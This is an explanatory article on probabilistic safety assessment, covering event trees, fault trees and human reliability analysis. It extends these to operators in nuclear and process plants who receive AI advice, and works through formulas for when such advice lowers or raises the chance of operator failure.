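# Probabilistic Safety Assessment of Decisions Made with AI Advice

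## Background: event trees, fault trees and human error

Probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), called probabilistic risk assessment in the United States, estimates how often a plant or process will have an accident. Analysts break each possible accident into a chain of events, give each event a probability, and combine the probabilities into a frequency, such as one accident in ten thousand years of operation. The method matured in nuclear power, where severe accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency by counting past ones. Engineers now also use it in fields such as offshore drilling and spaceflight.

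The chains of events in a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) involve people as well as equipment such as pumps and valves. An operator may have to notice a problem, diagnose it and act in time. An AI system that suggests a diagnosis or an action changes the operator's role, and the usual PSA tools have no obvious way to represent that change.

### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? They defined risk as the whole list of answers, with each entry giving a scenario, its probability and its damage. They disliked the common definition of risk as "probability times consequence" because it treats a rare catastrophe as equal to a frequent nuisance.

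Critics of the early reactor studies objected that such a list of accident scenarios can never be complete, and that the danger lies in the scenarios the analysts failed to imagine. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list can't be complete. They proposed adding a category called "other" and asking what evidence bears on its probability, starting with the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. That evidence is strong for a type of plant that has operated for decades, but much weaker for a device installed in the control room last year.

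They also separated two meanings of "probability". A frequency is the result of repeated trials and can in principle be measured, while a probability in their sense is a degree of belief, which an analyst can hold even about an event that has never occurred. A PSA mixes the two freely, so readers have to check whether each number is a frequency or a degree of belief.

### An event tree for a small plant

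An example is a vessel that needs constant cooling. If the normal cooling fails, a backup pump should start automatically. If the pump fails too, an operator must open a valve by hand to let water run down from a tank on the roof. If both backups fail, the vessel overheats and is damaged.

The loss of normal cooling is the initiating event, the disturbance that starts the sequence. An event tree runs forward from it and branches at each success or failure. Suppose that normal cooling fails once in ten years, that the pump line fails on 2% of the occasions when the plant needs it, and that the gravity line fails on 6% of the occasions that remain. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The tree then has three paths:

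| Sequence | Pump line | Gravity line | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | works | not needed | safe | 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 |
| 2 | fails | works | safe | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.94 = 0.00188 |
| 3 | fails | fails | damage | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.06 = 0.00012 |

Sequence 3 should occur about once in 8,300 years. The first row has no branch for the gravity line because the position of the valve makes no difference when the pump is running.

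The same arithmetic appears in working guides. Cross and Youngblood (2018), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications*, a draft for the US offshore industry, multiply an initiating frequency of 0.1 by failure probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03 to get 0.00006 per unit of time. They define the 0.03 as the probability that the second system fails *given* the initiating event and the failure of the first system. The qualification is essential. The general rule, which Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls essential to every calculation of this kind, is

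p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A).

An analyst may replace the last term with the plain probability of B only when A does not change that probability. In the small plant, the 6% must therefore apply to an operator who has just lost both the normal cooling and the pump, and who may be rattled, busy or short of time. An operator's record on quiet days is the wrong source for this figure.

### A fault tree for the same plant

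An event tree requires failure probabilities for whole systems, but those systems may fail too rarely for the probabilities to be estimated directly from records. A fault tree provides these probabilities by tracing a system's failure back to the combinations of causes that can produce it. The analyst stops at causes for which data exist, called basic events, and assigns each one a probability.

```
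No backup water reaches the vessel
└─ AND
   ├─ Pump line delivers no water
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ pump fails to start                  0.015
   │     └─ pump has no electric power           0.005
   └─ Gravity line delivers no water
      └─ OR
         ├─ valve sticks shut                    0.01
         └─ operator fails to open it in time    0.05
```

An OR gate passes a failure upward if any event below it occurs. When the probabilities are small, the analyst can add them, so 0.015 and 0.005 give the 2% in the event tree, and 0.01 and 0.05 give the 6%. The sum is slightly too high because both causes may be present at once. An AND gate passes a failure upward only if every event below it occurs. If the events are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

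A cut set is a combination of basic events sufficient to cause the failure at the top of the fault tree. It is minimal if removing any one event would leave the rest insufficient. The small plant has four minimal cut sets, each pairing one cause from the pump line with one from the gravity line. In the most probable one, the pump fails to start and the operator fails to open the valve, with a probability of 0.015 × 0.05 = 0.00075. The probabilities of all four add up to 0.0012, and multiplying by the initiating frequency of 0.1 per year gives the same 0.00012 per year as sequence 3.

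The two cut sets that contain the operator account for five-sixths of the accident frequency. Halving the operator's error probability would lower that frequency by about 42%, while a perfect valve would lower it by only 17%. Results like this make helping the operator attractive.

Now suppose that the pump also draws its water from the roof tank, and that the tank is empty one time in a thousand. An empty tank disables both lines at once, so it forms a minimal cut set by itself and adds 0.0001 per year, which nearly doubles the accident frequency to 0.00022. An analyst who added the empty tank to each line separately and then multiplied the two lines would get about 0.00013 and miss most of the effect. Fault trees go down to the level of tanks and power supplies largely to catch such shared causes.

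Cross and Youngblood use the example of a blowout preventer, the stack of valves that seals an oil well. Two control pods can close it, a yellow one in use and a blue one on standby, and the driller has to switch between them by hand. In one minimal cut set in their tree, the yellow pod fails and the driller fails to select the blue pod. They also print five of the 10,551 cut sets from a larger model of a "kick", a rush of fluid into the well during drilling. All five include the driller's failure to notice the kick or to act on it in time.

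### How people entered the model

In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the US Atomic Energy Commission, met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. The commission wanted to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident, which had not yet happened. According to Nuclear News (2021), Rasmussen proposed using fault trees, computers and a growing stock of operating data to add up the probabilities of many chains of component failures.

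Rasmussen and Saul Levine of the commission's staff directed the work for three years. It produced the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the present US regulator, later published its own history of the study, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). It says that the team took fault trees far beyond earlier efforts but presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than its limited data supported. After fierce criticism of the study, the NRC set up an outside committee in 1977, whose report praised the methodology but was otherwise scathing.

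WASH-1400 included human errors in its fault trees and treated them in the same way as equipment failures. NRC's *Failure Data Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) describes how two specialists independently estimated the error rate for each task to the nearest power of ten. A few rates came directly from experience. British operators had found that people left large hand valves in the wrong position after non-routine work about once in a hundred times. Most rates involved judgement. When the specialists visited plants, operators could easily describe normal running but were not always sure where the relevant switches were when asked to talk through an emergency. The specialists therefore assigned high error rates to the period just after a major accident. Human errors dominated the failure probability of several safety systems in the study.

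The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) came from weapons work. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces it to Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories, who presented it at a symposium in 1962. Through the rest of that decade, Swain and his colleagues collected data on human performance, chiefly to support the reliable assembly of nuclear weapons. After WASH-1400, Swain and H. E. Guttmann expanded the method into a handbook, which circulated as a draft in 1980 and reached its final form in 1983. By then the field was called human reliability analysis (HRA) and had most of its present vocabulary. A human failure event is a failure by people to do what an accident sequence requires. A human error probability is the probability of that event in a given situation. A performance-shaping factor is a condition, such as time pressure or training, that raises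 or lowers that probability.

Swain and Guttmann (1980) had modest aims for the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. They judged their probabilities adequate for ranking designs and procedures within a plant and for "gross comparisons among plants". The official record of the final version, Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, lists a second purpose, helping users recognise equipment and procedures that make mistakes likely. Decades later, Swain told Boring that the data tables should have changed far more than they did, and that the failure to gather harder data had disappointed him.

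### Omission and commission

Human reliability analysis (HRA) divides human errors into two broad kinds. An error of omission is a failure to carry out a required action. An error of commission is an action that is carried out wrongly or that the situation did not call for. *Human error classification and probabilities* (Vatn, 2021) uses the narrower phrase "failure of execution" for acts in the wrong order, at the wrong time or without the necessary precision.

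In one worked case in WASH-1400, safety pumps refill the reactor from a storage tank after a large pipe break. Some 20 to 30 minutes later the tank runs low, and an operator must open two valves so that the pumps can draw water that has collected in the bottom of the building. The analysts first estimated the probability that nobody would act. They assumed three people in the control room, each with a 1 in 10 chance of missing the need for action, and a further 1 in 10 chance that all three would overlook a falling meter. This gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that nobody acts before an alarm sounds. The three then have two minutes to respond, and each again has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, so the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is therefore 1 in 10 million. The analysts dropped this path from the model as negligible, though they warned that any human error rate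 below 1 in 100,000 deserves scepticism.

They then estimated a 1 in 100 chance that the operator would turn the wrong pair of switches, a 75% chance that the wrong pair would be the adjacent one with similar labels, and a 10% chance that the operator would fail to notice the mistake at the next step of the procedure. Multiplying these gives 0.00075, which they rounded to 1 in 1,000. On these figures, the error of commission is thousands of times more likely than the omission.

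Most of that gap comes from the assumption that people fail independently. For the omission, the analysts multiplied the failure probabilities of three people. For the switches, they counted only one person, because they had watched operators at work and thought it unlikely that anyone else would check. If the three people tended to miss the same cue for the same reason, the estimate of 1 in 10 million would be far too low.

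Omissions are also easier for an analyst to find than commissions. An event tree starts from the actions that the plant requires, so it already has a branch for each omission, such as failing to open the valve. The analyst has to imagine the commissions. In the small plant, an operator who wrongly believed that the backup pump was damaging itself might shut it down, and the tree above has no branch for a pump that works until somebody stops it. THERP dealt mainly with omissions such as skipped steps, as Boring notes, and later methods have tried to model commissions better. The commissions that THERP did cover were mostly slips, such as using the wrong switch. A deliberate act based on a mistaken diagnosis is harder to foresee, and a confident but mistaken adviser could prompt one.

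### What an advisory system is

An advisory system recommends a diagnosis or course of action for the case at hand to a person, who can decide otherwise. Nothing in the plant changes until the person acts.

This sets an advisory system apart from automation that acts by itself. In *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, Wen (2023) uses "AI" mainly for such automation, namely control systems and emergency shutdowns in chemical plants, with a human standing by in case they fail. Such equipment fits easily into a PSA. Wen starts from a standard method of the process industries, which multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each layer of protection. Typical failure probabilities are 0.01 for an automatic control loop and 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm. The automatic pump in the small plant is one such layer and has its own branch. An advisory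 system cannot be a layer, because it does no cooling itself and can affect the vessel only through the operator's decision. Wen also observes that researchers have mostly studied human error and AI failure separately.

The other boundary is between advisory systems and plain displays. A gauge that reads 14.5% reports a measurement, and the operator works out what it means. An advisory system does some of that interpretation and presents a conclusion. The distinction is not always sharp. Software that hides alarms it classifies as unimportant makes no explicit recommendation, but an operator who relies on the shortened list is relying on that classification.

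### Inside and outside the control loop

Where a recommendation goes matters as much as its source. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) sorts uses of AI in nuclear plants by their relation to the control loop, meaning the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time. Operators are part of this loop. The scheme is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments.

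The scheme has simple controllers at its centre, such as one that holds the level of a tank. A safety loop around them shuts the plant down in an emergency, and Bye thinks the industry is not ready for AI there. The full loop adds the control room, where AI could advise the operators. It could filter the many alarms that follow a disturbance, to supplement the operators' own analysis. It could propose a diagnosis or help operators choose and follow procedures. Bye also draws a box that bypasses the control room, for AI that runs the plant autonomously instead of advising operators, who could at most interrupt it.

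Maintenance and the review of past events lie outside the loop. The Halden project began using early forms of machine learning for maintenance in the 1990s, to check instrument signals. Language models now search and sort reports of past incidents. In both areas, the users are engineers with time to examine an answer before anything depends on it, so oversight should be easier.

AI advice can cross this boundary in two ways. Bad maintenance advice can leave a hidden fault that appears only when the equipment is needed in an accident. The error then entered the fault tree long before the initiating event. A tool for searching old incident reports also moves inside the loop once someone connects it to the control room and lets it advise operators during a disturbance, because the boundary depends on how the output is used, whatever the technology. Bye would then hold the tool to the same standard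 as any other adviser in the control room.

Bye also contrasts the accuracy that AI engineers may quote, such as 94% correct answers, with the failure rates required in nuclear process control, on the order of one in a million. This gap does not settle whether such an adviser would help, because operators do not reach one in a million either. Boring puts the usual error probability for skilled actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and WASH-1400 used 1 in 10 for an operator half an hour into a major accident. An adviser that is wrong 6% of the time might reduce errors in such an accident but increase them in skilled actions. Whether it helps depends on whether the adviser and the operator err in the same cases, and on what the operator does when they disagree.

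### One branch for the operator

The standard model does not account for either point. Boring writes that a node in the sequence has two possible outcomes, success or failure, whether it stands for a component or an operator. In the small plant, the operator's node has two branches, with a probability of 0.95 that the operator opens the valve in time and 0.05 that the operator leaves it shut.

Suppose that the owners install an adviser and the probability that the operator fails to open the valve falls from 0.05 to 0.03. In a thousand accidents that reach the operator, thirty now end with the valve shut instead of fifty. The adviser may have prevented twenty failures and caused none. It may also have prevented forty and caused twenty, in accidents where the operator would have opened the valve without advice. The branch probability is 0.03 in both cases, but the remedies differ, and the two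 probabilities would diverge as soon as the adviser became less accurate or the operator more trusting. An analyst has to split the operator's branch according to the advice the operator received to tell the two cases apart.

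## The event tree of an advised decision

The simplest way to split the operator's branch is to record whether the advice was right and whether the operator followed it. The online note *PSA Integration* proposes this four-way branch for every decision on which an AI system advises:

| Advice | Operator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| right | follows it | success |
| right | overrides it | possible error |
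| wrong | follows it | possible error |
| wrong | overrides it | success |

The tree now includes a path from wrong advice to the accident, which the single branch lacked. But the last row is mistaken, because an operator who rejects wrong advice may still be wrong. Suppose a tube has burst in a reactor's steam generator, the advisory system diagnoses a broken steam line, and the operator thinks a coolant pipe has broken. The operator overrides the advice but still follows the procedure for the wrong accident.

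The mistake can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that advice is wrong in 5% of accidents and that operators override 60% of the wrong advice. On the four-way branch, wrong advice then leads to failure with probability 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. If a third of the operators who override it are acting on a wrong diagnosis of their own, they add 0.05 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.01, which raises the failure probability by half. The last row holds only where there are exactly two possible answers, so that rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. This is true for a doctor deciding whether a lesion is present, but not for an operator choosing among several possible accidents.

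The first row has a different weakness, which is that it groups operators whom the advice corrected with operators who would have been right anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that ten scored decisions in much this way, by whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. They object that such a score cannot distinguish a person who recognised good advice from one who already held the same view. In a PSA, the advice would have prevented an accident in the first case and had no effect in the second.

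### Starting from the person's own judgement

A fuller tree begins one step earlier, with the conclusion that the person would reach without advice. It needs four probabilities:

- *h*, that the person's own judgement is wrong;
- *a*, that the advice is wrong, meaning that it would lead to failure in the actual situation if followed;
- *q*, that a person whose judgement is right keeps to it after wrong advice;
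- *r*, that a person whose judgement is wrong corrects it after right advice.

The person's own judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight paths. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call these eight combinations reliance patterns. They take the patterns from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), a study of how much AI support influences medical decisions. The table below lists the pattern names beside the probabilities in the tree.

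| Own judgement | Advice | Final decision | Probability | Reliance pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | (1 − h)(1 − a) | beneficial reliance |
| right | right | wrong | taken as 0 | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | (1 − h)aq | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | (1 − h)a(1 − q) | detrimental over-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | h(1 − a)r | beneficial over-reliance |
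| wrong | right | wrong | h(1 − a)(1 − r) | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | taken as 0 | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | ha | detrimental reliance |

Some names are confusing. "Beneficial over-reliance", for example, means that right advice corrected a wrong judgement. The operator who mistook the burst tube for a broken coolant pipe counted as a success in the four-way branch, but now belongs in the bottom row as a failure.

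Two rows have a probability of zero on the assumption that nobody abandons a right judgement that the advice confirms, and that nobody reaches the right answer when both the judgement and the advice are wrong. Campagner and colleagues call the corresponding rule Agreement, meaning that if the person and the AI give the same answer, that answer stands. They consider only decisions with two possible answers, so a person and an AI that are both wrong must agree. With several possible diagnoses, they can be wrong in different ways, and the disagreement might lead the operator to recheck the instruments and find the right answer. Counting all such cases as failures is therefore somewhat pessimistic.

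Researchers who study AI advice already have measures that match *q* and *r*. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their formulas from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. Relative self-reliance, which matches *q*, is the share of right final answers among cases where a participant was right at first and then received wrong advice. Relative AI reliance, which matches *r*, is the share of right final answers among cases where a participant was wrong at first and then received right advice. Both measures exclude cases where the participant and the AI agreed from the start, which, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, provide no information about reliance.

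These measures require a record of what the person thought before the advice arrived. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed obtained this record by asking participants to decide first, then letting them revise. When a control room display shows a diagnosis as soon as the alarms sound, the operator makes no judgement before the advice that could be recorded, so the analyst has to estimate *h* from operators who worked without the adviser.

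### The break-even condition

Three of the paths with non-zero probability end in failure. Adding them gives the probability of failure with advice:

F = (1 − h)a(1 − q) + ha + h(1 − a)(1 − r)

Without advice the probability of failure is simply *h*. Because ha and h(1 − a) add up to *h*, the formula can also take the form

F = h + (1 − h)a(1 − q) − h(1 − a)r

The second term is the probability that wrong advice spoils a right judgement, and the third is the probability that right advice repairs a wrong one. Advice lowers the probability of failure only if

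(1 − h)a(1 − q) < h(1 − a)r

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for accuracy instead of failure. Like the tree, the formula assumes that *h* and *a* are independent, so the person is no more likely to be wrong when the adviser is wrong. This is a strong assumption, since a confusing accident may well mislead both.

An operator with h = 0.02 and q = r = 0.5 gets 200 of 10,000 decisions wrong without advice. An adviser with a = 0.01 misleads the operator in 49 cases and corrects the operator in 99, which leaves 150 failures (F = 0.015). An adviser with a = 0.05 is right 95% of the time, but it misleads the operator in 245 cases and corrects the operator in 95. This leaves 350 failures (F = 0.035), 75% more than without advice.

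When people rarely err, good advice has little to correct. A perfect adviser whom the operator always obeyed could save only the 200 cases that the operator would have got wrong, while bad advice can spoil any of the other 9,800. Rearranging the condition shows how accurate the advice has to be:

a/(1 − a) < h/(1 − h) × r/(1 − q)

The next table gives the resulting limit on *a*. If the advice is wrong more often than this, it does more harm than good.

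| q | r | Limit when h = 0.001 | Limit when h = 0.02 | Limit when h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0004 | 0.009 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.093 | 0.36 |

An adviser that is right 94% of the time, the figure Bye used as an example, has a = 0.06. In the middle row, this adviser helps an operator who fails one time in ten but harms one who fails one time in fifty. In the bottom row, it helps both, because they reject most of the bad advice.

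The middle row is a special case. An operator with q = r = 0.5 gives way in half of all disagreements, whether the advice is right or wrong, and so has no ability to tell good advice from bad. Whenever q + r = 1, the formula reduces to

F = (1 − r)h + ra

This is a weighted average of the operator's and the adviser's error probabilities, so the advised operator cannot do better than the more accurate of the two. To do better than both, the operator must change a judgement more readily for right advice than for wrong advice, which means q + r must exceed 1. Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people adopted the advice in 34% of disagreements where it was right and resisted it in 80% of those where it was wrong, so q + r was 1.14.

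Berger and colleagues describe the same thing in terms of signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal from noise. Here *r* is a hit rate and 1 − *q* is a false-alarm rate. From these they calculate how well people distinguish right advice from wrong and, separately, how willing people are to take advice at all. The two need different remedies. Training that only makes operators more trusting raises *r* but lowers *q*, so it helps only if the adviser is accurate enough. Operators who get better at recognising bad advice benefit however accurate the adviser is.

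### Beating the adviser as well

The break-even condition compares an advised person with the same person working alone. Campagner and colleagues set a higher standard, which they call synergy and which requires the final decisions to be more accurate than those of either the person or the AI alone. They prove that, under Agreement, synergy occurs if and only if two conditions hold. The first, Algorithmic Correction, is that right advice repairs wrong judgements more often than wrong advice spoils right ones, which is the break-even condition. The second, Human Correction, is that people who override the AI are right more often than wrong.

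A PSA of an operator with an adviser needs only Algorithmic Correction, since the alternative is usually the same operator without the adviser. Human Correction is also relevant if the owners are considering letting the system act by itself.

Campagner and colleagues counted the eight patterns in seven sets of clinical decisions, in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided again. All seven sets met Algorithmic Correction, and in each the doctors did better with the AI than without it. Four sets failed Human Correction. In one of these four, radiologists assessing knee injuries on MRI scans were 76% accurate without advice and 77% accurate with it, while the AI alone was 80% accurate.

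The paper attributes such failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its errors. The MRI counts suggest a different explanation, because the radiologists did not seem to defer much to the AI. They abandoned a right judgement after wrong advice only 21 times, and kept one despite wrong advice 202 times. They also kept a wrong judgement despite right advice 238 times, so they made far more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

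The same counts show how often decisions followed the two paths that the tree sets to zero. In five of the seven sets, these paths made up at most 1.5% of decisions. They made up about 4% in a study of bowel lesions on video and 9% in a small study of spinal X-rays. In the bowel study, AI advice produced a net gain of 359 right answers in 10,580 decisions, and these two paths accounted for 72 of that gain.

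Errors of this size matter little in a clinic where doctors are wrong a quarter of the time, but they would matter in a control room. Suppose that operators with h = 0.02 abandon 1% of the correct judgements that correct advice has confirmed. This adds about 0.0097 to F. The adviser with a = 0.01 then gives a failure probability of 0.0247 instead of 0.015, which is worse than the operators' 0.02 without advice. Some of these reversals would occur without advice, because people sometimes change their minds when they reconsider. To find out how many, an experiment would need a group that reconsiders without advice.

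### Drawing the tree as a Bayesian network

An event tree becomes unwieldy when the same conditions affect many branches. Stress, for instance, may raise the chances of misreading a gauge and of accepting bad advice. Analysts often use a Bayesian network for such problems. Kabir and Papadopoulos (2019), in *Applications of Bayesian Networks and Petri Nets*, describe it as a set of nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. Each node is a variable, and an arrow runs from one variable to another that it directly affects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

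The advised decision needs three nodes. Arrows run from the person's own judgement and from the advice to the final decision, whose table contains the assumptions of the event tree:

| Own judgement | Advice | Probability that the final decision is right |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1 |
| right | wrong | q |
| wrong | right | r |
| wrong | wrong | 0 |

The network gives the same F as the formula when the tables of the other two nodes contain *h* and *a*. An analyst can then add a node for stress, with arrows to every node that stress affects.

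A network also works backwards, from an effect to its probable causes, by Bayes' theorem:

p(A given B) = p(B given A) × p(A) / p(B)

Suppose the operator with h = 0.02 and q = r = 0.5 has made a wrong final decision. If a = 0.05, the advice was wrong in 73% of such cases. If a = 0.01, it was wrong in only 34%, and in the other 66% the operator did not follow correct advice. An investigator could use these figures to decide where to look first.

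*Bayesian belief networks for human reliability analysis* (Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang, 2015) attributes the growing popularity of these networks partly to the shortage of data in the field. A network lets an analyst combine a few measurements with expert judgement and keep track of the uncertainty. It does not improve the judgements, and a finished network shows measured and guessed values to the same number of decimal places.

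### A reactor operator with an adviser

Lee, Kim and Seong (2008), in *An analytical approach to quantitative effect estimation of operation advisory system*, built a network of this kind for a nuclear control room. The letters *q* and *r* are theirs. They wrote the probability that an advised operator correctly assesses the situation as

(1 − h)[(1 − a) + aq] + h(1 − a)r

in the notation used here, which is 1 − F.

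Their scenario is a ruptured steam generator tube in a pressurised-water reactor. Hot, radioactive water from the core flows through the tubes and boils clean water outside them, so a rupture lets radioactive water into the steam circuit. The protection system would normally shut down, or "trip", the reactor automatically, but the pressure sensors it relies on have all failed from a common cause. The team ran the accident on a simulator and confirmed that no automatic signal came. The operator therefore has to work out what has happened, trip the reactor by hand and then isolate the damaged steam generator.

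They first drew a human reliability analysis (HRA) event tree with four steps: reading the indicators, assessing the situation, choosing the operations and carrying them out. The operator succeeds only if all four go right. Four computer aids support the steps:

- Digital indicators replace analogue ones.
- A fault diagnosis system lists possible faults and their expected causes.
- A computerised procedure system lets the operator check off each completed step.
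- An operation validation system warns the operator about actions that do not suit the situation.

The digital indicators and the checklist only lower the error probability of an existing step. The fault diagnosis system adds new branches, because it can be right or wrong and the operator can agree or disagree with it. The validation system also adds branches, because it may detect a wrong action and the operator may then heed the warning.

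The team turned this tree into a Bayesian network and attached it to an earlier model of how operators interpret their instruments. The plant can be in four states: normal operation, a loss of coolant, a tube rupture or a broken steam line. Before looking at the instruments, the operator gives each accident a probability of 0.0001. Fifteen indicators can each show an increase, a decrease or no change, and each indicator's sensor has a 0.001 probability of having failed. The operator is supposed to use Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of the four states with every reading.

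These numbers make the simulated operator cautious. Suppose only a tube rupture would make radiation rise in the steam circuit, and the indicator shows a rise. The probability of a rupture goes up from 0.0001 to only about 0.5, because a sensor that has failed high is an equally likely explanation. With all 15 indicators, a skilled operator without aids assigns a probability of 0.9925 to a tube rupture.

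The published failure probability of 0.0174 combines the remaining 0.0075, taken as the probability of a wrong diagnosis, with a 0.01 chance of skipping a step in a long procedure. Treating 0.0075 as an error probability is questionable, because the 0.9925 is a degree of belief, and a real operator who was 99% sure of a tube rupture would presumably act on that diagnosis every time. The model in effect assumes that such operators act on a different diagnosis in 0.75% of accidents.

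Lee and colleagues compared seven combinations of aids. They ran each with the fault diagnosis and validation systems working correctly 99.9%, 99% or 95% of the time. Their results for a skilled operator who has to trip the reactor, rounded to four places, are:

| Case | Aids | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.0174 | 0.0174 | 0.0174 |
| 2 | digital indicators | 0.0145 | 0.0145 | 0.0145 |
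| 3 | fault diagnosis | 0.0140 | 0.0166 | 0.0292 |
| 4 | digital indicators and fault diagnosis | 0.0120 | 0.0142 | 0.0263 |
| 5 | computerised procedures | 0.0139 | 0.0139 | 0.0139 |
| 6 | digital indicators, fault diagnosis and procedures | 0.0050 | 0.0095 | 0.0195 |
| 7 | all four | 0.0050 | 0.0095 | 0.0195 |

Cases 6 and 7 are identical because the validation system catches wrong-switch errors, which the trip task does not include. In the second task, where the operator might isolate the wrong steam generator, the full set of aids lowers a skilled operator's failure probability from 0.0228 to 0.0067 at 99.9% reliability, and to 0.0212 at 95%.

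The full set of aids cuts the probability of failing to trip the reactor by 71% at 99.9% reliability but raises it by about 12% at 95%. Much of the benefit has little to do with advice. At 99.9%, the fault diagnosis system alone lowers the probability by 0.0035, while the full set lowers it by 0.0125. More than half of the unaided failures come from skipped steps, which a diagnosis cannot prevent.

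The other aids also hide some of the harm from the fault diagnosis system. At 95% reliability, that system alone raises the failure probability to 0.0292, and adding the digital indicators and the checklist lowers it to 0.0195. For an owner who already has the computerised procedures, the right baseline is 0.0139, not the failure probability of a control room with no aids. From that baseline, adding the digital indicators and this fault diagnosis system would make failure 40% more likely.

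The formula does not reproduce every value in the published table. For Case 3, with the 0.0075 and 0.01 above and the paper's values for a skilled operator, q = r = 0.5, the comparison is:

| Reliability of the fault diagnosis system | From the formula | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.0142 | 0.0140 |
| 99% | 0.0187 | 0.0166 |
| 95% | 0.0385 | 0.0292 |

At 99%, the formula and the network give different answers about whether the system helps, because their results fall on either side of the unaided probability of 0.0174. The break-even condition gives the same answer as the formula, that the system does not help. With q = r = 0.5, the adviser has to be wrong less often than the operator, but its error probability is 0.01 and the operator's is 0.0075. The network may contain relations that the printed equations omit.

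The paper's claim that the aids work better together than separately is similarly doubtful. At 99.9%, the separate reductions from digital indicators, fault diagnosis and procedures add up to 0.0100, while the three together give a reduction of 0.0125. In the printed event tree, reductions at different steps add up almost exactly, and the effects of two aids that both improve the diagnosis should overlap. The tree therefore does not explain the extra 0.0025.

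### Where q and r came from

Lee and colleagues took this model's error probabilities for reading indicators, skipping steps and using the wrong switches from Swain and Guttmann's handbook. They assumed the values of *q* and *r*, because the advisory systems were still under development and nobody had measured how operators responded to them. They set both at 0.5 for skilled operators and 0.3 for novices, reasoning that skilled operators are better at spotting mistakes. They also assumed the three reliability levels and a 70% chance that a skilled operator heeds a correct warning from the validation system (50% for a novice). They called the model a feasibility study and asked for experiments.

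The paper does not discuss what these values imply. A skilled operator with q = r = 0.5 cannot tell right advice from wrong. A novice with q = r = 0.3 does worse than chance, giving up a right diagnosis 70% of the time when the advice is wrong but correcting a wrong diagnosis only 30% of the time when the advice is right. There is no obvious reason for novices to behave this way. The assumption probably came from treating *q* and *r* as two measures of general skill, but a novice who defers to the machine would have a low *q* and a high *r*.

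In *Experimental Approach to Effect Estimation of Decision Support Systems* (2007), two of the same researchers, Lee and Seong, asked 17 graduate students in nuclear engineering to identify accidents on a small simulator. Over eight events, the students made an average of 0.88 diagnosis errors without aids and 0.65 with a fault diagnosis system. These averages amount to about 15 and 11 errors in total, a difference too small to support firm conclusions. When the researchers also counted errors in following procedures and operating controls, the overall failure probability was about 21% without aids and about 8% with all of them.

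These figures correspond to *h* and F. They do not determine *q* and *r*, because Lee and Seong did not report how often the system was wrong or what the students did when it was. If the fault diagnosis system was always right, the drop from 15 errors to 11 implies that *r* was about 0.27, and *q* could have had any value. If it was sometimes wrong, *r* must have been higher to offset the errors the system caused.

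## Wrong advice as a failure event

In Lee and colleagues' model, whether advice helped the operator depended on a reliability figure that they assumed. To replace this assumption with an estimate of *a*, an analyst has to define a failure, list its causes and find evidence on how often each occurs. Reliability engineers count such failures per demand, which means per occasion when a system has to work. For an adviser, a demand is a point in an accident sequence where an operator must make a decision and would use the advice.

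### What counts as a failure

Control room displays raised a similar problem before AI advisers did. A display cannot move a valve, so methods for finding unsafe control actions tend to miss its errors. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (Bao, Shorthill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US Department of Energy, calls such errors unsafe information flows and distinguishes four kinds: information is missing when someone needs it, appears when nobody needs it, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or has the wrong value. The analyst also has to name the context and the loss. For example, a "stove is hot" light that stays dark is a failure if somebody then touches the stove and gets burned.

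Advice can fail in all four ways, and because it is usually given in words, it can also be incomplete or misleading. The examples below come from the small cooling plant, when the pump has failed and the operator should open the valve.

| Failure | Example | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | advice to keep restarting the pump and leave the valve shut | counts towards *a* |
| missing | a blank screen | the operator decides alone |
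| late | advice to open the valve, after the vessel has overheated | as missing, plus any time lost in waiting |
| incomplete | advice to open the valve, with no mention of the pin that locks it | counts towards *a* if following it to the letter would fail |
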